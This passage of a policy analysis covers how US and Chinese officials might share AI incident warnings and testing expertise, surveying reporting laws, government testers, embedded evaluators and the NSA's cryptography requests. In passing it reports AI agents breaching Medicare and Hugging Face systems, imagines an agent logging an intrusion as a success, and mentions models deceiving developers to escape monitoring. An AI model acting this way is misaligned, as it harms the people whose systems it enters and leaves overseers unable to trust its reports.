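The two governments also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI system broke into a military network, the incident could fall under both the AI safety channel and the military one, so the governments will need to decide in advance which to use.

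### Shenzhen

On November 10 Bessent set out his plans in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. He also wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation and careful management of differences at the same dinner, according to Ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

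The testing item depends most on technical staff. A treasury secretary and a vice premier can agree that companies should test their models, but comparing the companies' methods requires someone who has run such tests. A year earlier, the committee's Track 2 delegates had recommended that both governments add such people to their delegations.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks, and Trump named farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for cooperation. Xinhua reported both remarks in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

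Bessent made a more specific announcement the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions," which left some doubt about how far the agreement went. The second phrase would allow a drone to choose a minor target without human involvement. Xinhua's account mentions no military agreement, only Xi's general remark about human control.

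If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Neither needed any company's consent, but Washington, at least, would need it for an agreement on testing models before release.

Bessent also said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump, also in Shenzhen, opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

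It is unclear whether anything in Shenzhen counted as the promised second round. On November 24 the Chinese outlet Caixin still described that round as due in November, beside an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri. Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs would also take up their time.

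### What the chief executives asked for

Executives attended some of these occasions without taking part in the talks. Jensen Huang of Nvidia joined Trump's delegation to Beijing late, in May. At the banquet there, guests including Lei Jun, the head of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, lined up for selfies with Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models (WOKV, 2026). Executives can speak to a president about chips or safety at a dinner, but no one else learns what they said, so an official who later heard the same point from a negotiator could not know where it came from.

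On September 23, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Roytburg describes what each proposed.

Amodei wanted governments to proceed in stages. They would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Altman asked for fast incident reporting shared among countries.

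The American government had already proposed the least demanding part of this. Bessent proposed the incident channel three days before the speeches, so they could not have prompted it, though the executives may have argued for it in private earlier. His version covered two countries, while both executives wanted something wider. It also left out verification, the hardest part of Amodei's plan. Verifying a limit on training would require giving inspectors some access to data centers and company records, which nobody in Washington was offering Beijing.

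Executives can propose more than officials can because they do not need approval from a foreign government or Congress. Their speeches are therefore useful for widening the discussion but a rather poor guide to what is achievable. A Chinese official who took Amodei's plan for the American position would have been badly mistaken, since Trump had told the General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

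The two men also did not speak for their industry, so the government had no single industry view to adopt. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented in an interview with NBC News the same week, which Roytburg cites as a sign that American technology companies were not united behind them.

The most awkward testimony for Amodei and Altman came from Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. Delangue told the council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team fought off the attack with an open model from China. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but the incident was real and suggests that access to capable models can matter to a victim as much as a warning does.

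Pakistan's foreign minister objected for a different reason, saying that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to others. Pakistan had joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries. Many of those countries would probably see a safety regime designed by Anthropic and OpenAI as one more thing rich countries control.

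### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society argues that mistrust and an "expertise-authority gap" within both governments will hold back the official dialogue. It says the bodies best able to evaluate AI models have little power to act on the results, and those with that power cannot evaluate the models.

The American side fits this description fairly well. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has more experience evaluating frontier models than anyone outside the companies, but it works by voluntary agreement and can't stop a release. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June executive order on testing, but its usual work is defending networks. The National Security Agency has technical skill and plenty of influence, but a spy agency is an odd choice to open talks with Beijing. The State Department's arms control bureau deals with escalation and strategic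 stability, but it did not run the American side of the 2024 talks. Bessent has the president's authority to negotiate, but his department has little history in the field and only a small staff for it.

Washington can stop a model, at least until a court rules otherwise, so the argument goes too far when it describes American power over model releases as practically nonexistent. The Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the officials who issued it belong to the same department as the evaluators at CAISI. Washington lacks an established procedure for getting from a test result to a decision, and a Chinese negotiator would want to know about such a procedure before trusting an American promise.

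Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the agency that runs the US weapons laboratories already tests AI models for nuclear risks. Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological misuse may be the easiest subject for early technical exchanges, because neither country wants third parties to gain such abilities. Cyberattacks are much harder to discuss because each government suspects the other of carrying them out, but the Americans reportedly planned to raise them in New York.

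China has more formal authority over its AI companies than the United States does, but that authority is spread among more offices. A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also requires developers of large language models to pass a security assessment. No American agency has a comparable routine power. But the Cyberspace Administration specializes in controlling online information, and its head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. A model that passes a review of its political content could still be good at hacking into power stations.

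Other Chinese ministries are responsible for industrial standards, cybercrime, state security and economic planning. The Foreign Ministry can discuss principles abroad but relies on professors at Tsinghua University for technical advice. He Lifeng, the Politburo member responsible for trade and finance, outranks most of the people he would need to consult, but the internet regulator answers to Cai Qi, who is also Xi's chief of staff. If He Lifeng's staff received an alert, they would have to pass it to another part of the government before anyone could investigate it.

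The Chinese government has a reasonable starting point for technical talks. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national standards committee in September 2025, grades risks and covers loss of control as well as cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. American officials could compare its risk categories with their own without asking for secrets. Asia Society also suggests watching whether Beijing adds Zeng Yi to its delegation. Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, heads a safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations on AI.

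The gap in technical knowledge is an obstacle in 2026 mainly because the right experts are harder to get. Ministers have often negotiated about things they don't understand, and in 1988 the foreign ministers sent for weapons scientists. Bessent can borrow an evaluator from CAISI at any time, but he has to ask the company for an engineer who knows how a particular unreleased model behaves. The company may refuse, or send a lobbyist along with the engineer.

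### From a company's logs to Beijing

An AI incident would test all these arrangements at once. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor and called the incident "completely unacceptable."

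At least nine weeks passed between the breach in June and the arrival of the news in September. Australia is also an American ally with close intelligence ties, and it had no particular reason to think that the United States was attacking its health system. China would be more likely to suspect an attack.

If an American company's AI agent broke into a health insurance database in Shanghai while doing a routine job for a customer, a warning to Beijing would have to pass through several people.

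| Step | Who acts | What published rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the incident | The company or the victim | No deadline for noticing |
| Tell an American authority | The company | In California, 15 days for a "critical safety incident," or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Tell the federal government | California officials | They may pass the report on, with no deadline |
| Decide whether to warn Beijing | Federal officials | No published threshold |
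| Deliver and explain the warning | Federal officials, with the company's help | No published procedure |

The company may not notice a harmful job for some time, because its monitoring has to pick that job out from millions of ordinary ones, and the agent may have recorded it as a success. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because a copy running on someone else's computer sends no logs to its developer. Moonshot, for example, could not report what a downloaded Kimi model had done in Ohio, even if it wanted to.

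The victim might well notice the break-in first. Rules that took effect in China in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities. Officials in Beijing could therefore know within a day that someone using American servers had broken into a Chinese health database, while the company in California still had two weeks to file its report. By the time a warning arrived, the officials might already have concluded that the break-in was an attack, and a truthful explanation would look like an excuse. The experts who met in Thailand in 2024 found much the same problem when they imagined a weapon with a faulty algorithm.

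Once engineers find the breach, the company has reasons to hesitate before reporting it. Its lawyers will worry that doing so would mean admitting an offense under Chinese law, and the customer may have a contract that protects its data. Someone also has to work out whether the breach was an accident, with the agent acting on its own, or a crime ordered by the customer, and that could take days.

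American intelligence agencies break into Chinese networks too, reportedly with help from Anthropic's Mythos model, so the Treasury would need to be sure that an intrusion was not a secret American operation before telling Beijing it was accidental. The company cannot confirm this, and the agency that knows may be reluctant to say. A false assurance would ruin the channel, and a slow one might not be much better, so it would be sensible to send a short notice first and admit what is still unknown.

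Even a prompt warning has to be specific enough for the other side to use. Chinese investigators would want the time of the breach, the internet addresses involved and a description of what the agent was trying to do. Only the company's engineers could answer most of their further questions, and some answers would expose how the model works. A government that wanted the channel to work would decide beforehand which engineers to call at night and what they may disclose.

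An alert from China would face some of the same difficulties. The Chinese government could more easily demand a company's logs, but the company or local officials might play down a failure that embarrassed them. He's staff would also need the security ministries' consent to share information about it. Washington would then have to decide whether an admission that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control was genuine or a cover for espionage.

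### What American companies must report

The clearest duties to report AI incidents in the United States come from state law. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

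New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but the publicity might matter. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day.

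These deadlines are much shorter than nine weeks, but they might not have applied to the Medicare breach. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, the theft of a model's weights that causes either, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has clearly grown. An agent that breaks into a foreign health portal, hurts nobody and doesn't try to hide it probably meets none of these conditions.

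The definition is reasonable for the state legislators, who were trying to learn about disasters and near-disasters. A channel between rivals needs a different one, because Beijing most urgently needs to hear about incidents that could be mistaken for an American attack, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could move first on cooperation with China while Washington moved slowly. California has the companies and a reporting law, but the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, and state officials don't know what American intelligence agencies are doing in Chinese networks. California could more usefully widen its reporting law to cover intrusions into foreign government systems, and send those reports to Washington the same day.

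## 2024 to 2026: evaluators, academics and former employees as other voices

Officials who can't judge an AI model themselves can consult people other than the company that built it. The US government employs its own testers, and several institutes in a Chinese research network do similar work. A few outside evaluators now work inside the American companies. Professors and former company staff can also explain the technology, often more freely than current employees. None of these people can promise what a company will do, and most also have trouble with at least one of the other three tests.

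### The American government's testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the companies had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the center's parent body.)

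Companies often give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who gets a refusal learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Few people outside the companies see models in this state, so CAISI's evaluators easily pass the test of knowledge.

People usually acquire this kind of knowledge by working at a frontier company, but in April 2026 that experience counted against one candidate. The Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, but he lasted four days. Asia Society reports that the White House pushed him out over his time at Anthropic, which was then quarreling with the Department of War. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realized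 where he had worked. According to The Daily Signal, a Commerce Department official gave no reason, saying only that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

A government may reasonably worry that a tester still favors a former employer. But few new AI PhDs go into government, and if experience at a frontier company disqualifies people, the center will struggle to find anyone who knows how these models work.

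Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported. By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center receives $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and roughly what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every five hours in the first half of 2026.

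Losing its public reports probably hurt the center's credibility more than its changes of leadership did. In June administration officials told it to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Around the same time, the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's newest models after about two weeks. Anthropic then announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong," according to Mitchell's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. That may be true, but without a published review, anyone in Beijing who wanted to know what the government's testers thought had to rely on Anthropic's account.

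Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or industry pressure will soften the findings, while others expect the center to get more attention and money. The change might help slightly in talks with China, because Chinese officials probably never thought of a Commerce Department unit as independent and would have some use for an evaluator close to the president.

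A bigger obstacle in Beijing is that CAISI also assesses Chinese models, as it did with DeepSeek's V4. NIST says one purpose of the company agreements is to understand "the state of international AI competition." A CAISI evaluator who came to discuss shared test methods would belong to the office that measures how far behind China is. For this reason, Asia Society considers the center a politically awkward formal counterpart. It adds that US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended.

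### Classified tests

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 gave the leading role in testing models for cyberattack abilities to other agencies. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified way of measuring these abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The agencies must consult the Commerce Department. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, which the White House rejected in May, did not require this consultation.

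Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The rejected draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. Under the order, the section on testing can't be used to create a mandatory licensing system. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to require a license for Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as effectively creating a licensing regime. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) was right to call the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

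The order will give some government testers classified knowledge that limits what they can discuss. An evaluator who knows the classified threshold cannot disclose it to a Chinese delegation, and has to be careful even with general questions because the answers might reveal it. A delegation that wants a relaxed conversation about test methods might do well to include an evaluator who has never seen the classified tests.

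The order also gives the Treasury technical work that could help the dialogue. Besides helping with the testing, the Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate how companies and agencies find and repair software flaws. Scott Bessent may therefore soon have Treasury staff who can explain a cyber incident to him.

According to Asia Society, the nuclear weapons laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration are the only parts of the US government that have regularly run classified evaluations of frontier models, starting with Anthropic's in April 2024. Their testers resemble the weapons designers of 1988 more closely than any other candidates do. They have clearances, the government controls the secrets they work with, and they can recognize a dangerous answer about a bomb when most company researchers could not. However, they know about only one kind of misuse, and they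 can examine a company's model only if the company agrees.

It is also unclear who their Chinese counterparts would be. Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese testing institutes have arrangements with the security agencies to test models under classified conditions. China's weapons academy would understand the nuclear side, but its contacts with the American laboratories ended in 1999.

### A network opposite an agency

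The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the Chinese body most often compared with CAISI. It appeared in February 2025, around an international AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, not a government agency. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and CCID, a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry. Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Andrew Yao, who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, helped bring them together.

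Several of the association's members test models, though the association itself does not. The Shanghai laboratory has the strongest record of these members. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, written with Concordia AI, which connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers.

If the two countries wanted a common way to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, CAISI could adopt one as soon as its superiors approved. It could then try the method on unreleased models from any of the five companies with signed agreements that were willing. CnAISDA could recommend the method to its members, but each institute would presumably decide for itself, and none of them could make DeepSeek hand over a model. CnAISDA seems to have good relations with the leading Chinese companies, but Asia Society doubts that the association's testers work as closely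 with them as CAISI's do with American companies. The Beijing Academy of AI is on the US Entity List, which would complicate any joint work with it.

This mismatch is easy to overstate, since CAISI can't compel a company to do anything either. The network also includes people with better political connections than most American evaluators. Xue also chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance, and the Foreign Ministry relies on his institute for advice. An American could probably learn more from Xue about what Beijing might accept than from a Chinese engineer who runs tests. Asia Society hopes the official dialogue will lead Beijing to concentrate testing in a few members and give them some power. Until that happens, American officials will have to find out which institute does what and approach each one separately.

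### Outsiders inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

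OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four of these embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence. A bank examiner works for the government and can't be dismissed by the bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic also interpreted "narrow" loosely when it cut material from METR's November assessment, but METR disclosed the cuts, so readers at least knew that something important was missing.

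Embedded assessors know more about unreleased models than anyone else outside the company and the government. In talks, they could safely discuss little beyond what they had published. A Chinese listener would have some reason to believe them, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about one of Anthropic's risk reports. But METR's judgment of Anthropic is not evidence about Google's models, and OpenAI's assessors can judge only what falls within their agreed scope.

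The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The plan carries out a voluntary safety pact from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work without them. In early November, ABC News noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

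Audits might eventually suit diplomacy better than assessments do. A government could show a rival an auditor's signed statement that a company follows certain rules, and it wouldn't have to reveal how the company's models work. Beijing would still need a reason to trust the auditor, whom the company chooses and presumably pays.

### What it can cost to talk

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). The companies evidently tolerate staff voicing some opinions in public, but sharing information is more dangerous.

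On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to the Associated Press.

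Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers sent and what their instructions were. The two accounts also overlap, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely doing what the job seems to require. The dispute matters for talks with China because it reportedly concerned an American evaluator whom OpenAI itself made an embedded assessor about a month later. A company researcher invited to meet professors from Tsinghua would be wise to get written permission that lists the subjects they may discuss.

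### Professors and people who have left

Academics can usually speak without a company's permission. Around the Beijing summit in May 2026, several Chinese professors published their hopes for the AI dialogue. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, summarized them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommended narrower projects, such as technical exchanges on evaluating models, joint exercises, and a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

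Four months later the governments agreed on an incident channel. The Americans proposed it, so Xiao's article may have had no influence. But the article shows that an expert without access to any secret model could identify a subject the two governments would agree on.

Chinese academics can also help show what Beijing may not accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favored exchanges on evaluation methods and incident reports, but wrote that China would not let Washington fold it "passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Chinese diplomats would probably raise the same objection if American officials asked them to sign on to CAISI's test procedures. Other Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model without access to it. According to Asia Society, people in Washington can easily interpret that as a request for American technology.

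Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, may be the academic both sides find most credible. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by experts from many countries. In a May 2026 essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and influential foreign policy institute, cited the report to argue that AI was advancing rapidly and its risks had become a global issue. The essay also used Anthropic's Mythos model as an example, so Chinese experts do not dismiss everything that comes from an American company.

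The example also shows the main weakness of academics. Like the private seismologists who went to Kazakhstan in 1986, they can measure only what they have access to. They can test open-weight models, and a professor in Montreal can pay to use most closed ones. But a professor who wasn't selected to use Mythos had to rely largely on what Anthropic chose to reveal about it. This hardly matters for general questions, such as how to design a fair test, but it matters a great deal if officials want to know what models will be able to do next spring.

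Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing, are in a similar position with DeepSeek. They may hear more through CnAISDA's contacts than Bengio hears from American companies, but they work for Chinese state institutions and are less free to criticize their government. Both are still good people to ask whether a proposed test makes scientific sense.

Former employees start with better knowledge, but it becomes outdated. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The resignation set off a wide public discussion, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026). The warning is easier to believe because Coxon gave up a well-paid job.

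A former employee's knowledge of a particular model is out of date within months, because the company trains new ones, but knowledge of how the company makes decisions lasts longer. Someone who has watched managers weigh a bad test result against a release date could tell a foreign government a lot about how far to trust the company's promises, though a contract probably forbids sharing the most useful details. Burns's experience suggests that leaving a company does not always persuade one's own government, let alone a rival one.

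### Can an industry body speak for competitors?

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint safety body, can pass on methods that its members are willing to share, such as the classifier that detects conversations about nuclear weapons. Asia Society expects any agreement between the two governments to need the Forum's advice. But the Forum cannot take a position on questions that divide its members, and large American AI companies disagree about open models and how strict safety rules should be. Competition law also makes it risky for rival companies to agree to limit their own development.

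The Forum could do more by reporting figures than by stating positions. If each member tested its safeguards against the same set of attacks and counted the failures, the Forum could give officials the range of results without naming any company. But the Forum has so few members that a well-informed reader could probably guess which company had the worst result, and that company might refuse to take part.

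The table sets out how each group does on the four tests.

| Candidate | Knows the technology? | May disclose it? | Can commit the builders? | Will the other side believe them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI evaluators | Yes, including some unreleased American models | General methods; results only with permission | No | Doubtful while CAISI publishes no reviews and also rates Chinese models |
| Nuclear laboratory testers | Yes, on nuclear misuse | Very little | No | Probably, if they meet fellow weapons scientists |
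| CnAISDA's institutes | Good on testing, weaker on unreleased Chinese models | Published work, within state secrecy rules | No | Yes, as a guide to official thinking |
| Embedded assessors | Yes, for the companies that admit them | What remains after redaction | No | More than company staff |
| Academics | Yes, for released models | Almost anything they know, though less freely in China | No | Often |
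| Former employees | Yes, but it dates quickly | Opinions; few details | No | Sometimes, if leaving cost them something |
| Frontier Model Forum | Through its members | What the members agree to share | No | Not much, since its members are American companies |

Only a government could change the fourth column's entry to yes, by passing a law, buying the laboratories or getting promises from the companies before it negotiates.

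### Officials in front, companies behind

Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants the American and Chinese governments to hold narrow talks on extreme risks, beginning with how to test for them. He rejects any deal in which Washington loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Under his proposal, American officials would consult closely with frontier developers.

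He also says neither side should explain how its testers try to get a model to reveal sensitive data, or pass on specialized knowledge in fields such as biology that could make a model more dangerous.

Export controls and antitrust law cause much less trouble when companies advise their own government. Officials can also compare what several companies tell them. They would need to hear from Meta and Nvidia as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Otherwise, the American position might favor closed models and tight chip controls simply because of which companies officials had consulted.

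But advisers who stay behind can be slow to help, as James Fisk found in Geneva in 1958. AI officials could have the same problem if a Chinese delegate asked why two tests of one model gave different results and the only person who knew was asleep in San Francisco. The delegation would do better to have the engineers in the building, where it could consult them without having them speak for it.

A company's advice does not bind the company, so Singer's proposal needs something more to pass the test of authority. September's voluntary safety pact offers a partial model. If Washington can get six companies to promise to hire auditors, it could also ask them to commit to a testing standard before Bessent offers it to Beijing. Those promises would be less binding than a law but more binding than a chief executive's speech to the Security Council.

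### What state control would change

Governments could instead take control of the companies. The Cairo Review discusses this possibility at length, without recommending it, and describes how it could happen gradually. A government first demands information about models, then requires companies to get permission for some training or releases, and then brings them into classified work. Outright seizure would come last, probably after a crisis. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill on superintelligence already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures," which The Cairo Review interprets as early contingency planning.

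State ownership would solve the two problems that a company researcher has and the weapons designer of 1988 did not. The state could release test data without asking anyone and order every laboratory to carry out an agreement.

In the United States, a government takeover would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution that might take years to resolve. In China, it could drive away the best researchers. It would also give governments a much less complete monopoly than they had over bomb designs, because powerful open-weight models are already in circulation.

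State control would not make AI researchers more believable. Chinese analysts already cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, as evidence that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's principles. Americans often assume that Chinese companies are effectively state-owned. The Cairo Review warns that each government may mistake the other's growing oversight for preparation for war. A state AI scientist in 2026 would have the same loyalties as the weapons designers of 1988 but would lack the measuring instruments they had.

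Partial control also has problems. Before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned American officials of a way around the model's safeguards. Intelligence agencies were probably also involved. The Cairo Review concludes that the participants improvised the decision.

### The NSA's request about cryptography

The best recent evidence of how far Washington directs what companies know concerns mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI privately in the summer of 2026 that they were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

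The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, but Reuters reported on December 6 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused (cited in Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). Anthropic had held off since October and Google since November, according to Faisal (2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

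OpenAI and Anthropic replied publicly on December 5 in a joint statement that did not mention a pause. They said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards that can withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

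On this one subject, the NSA apparently obtained, just by asking, much of what the Atomic Energy Commission had by law. But the companies still own the findings, and they brought the matter to the government themselves. They also told the public that the weaknesses existed, which a Los Alamos scientist could not have done without permission.

That may not last, because the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and would limit what commercial users can do with AI to find weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency would also get the first look at significant findings. A mathematician at Anthropic would then need government approval to do research the company had paid for, and could discuss it only with people the government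 trusted. That is close to the position of a Western Electric engineer under the Restricted Data rules, but the NSA's rules would cover only one field and leave most of the company's knowledge unrestricted.

VandeHei calls the government's approach smart and proactive, and keeping an unrepaired weakness quiet was surely sensible. He pays less attention to the NSA's own interest in breaking into foreign systems. Learning of a weakness first could let the agency exploit it before anyone repaired it. VandeHei reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If so, the government already has more power over releases than the June order suggests, and a Chinese negotiator cannot find out how it uses that power.

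The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. China has excellent mathematicians too. Yao won his Turing Award partly for work on cryptography and would be well qualified to judge the American findings, but he is among the people the NSA would least want to see them, because he is a professor in Beijing.

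The governments can discuss the danger without discussing the mathematics. The NSA has publicly urged organizations to move to the newer encryption standards and published instructions for doing so, which a bank in Shanghai can read. As with the coded locks on nuclear weapons, a rival can learn that a precaution is worth taking without learning the details that would help an attacker. But if He Lifeng asked Bessent how soon the older encryption might fail, Bessent would need the consent of both the companies and the NSA to give a useful answer.
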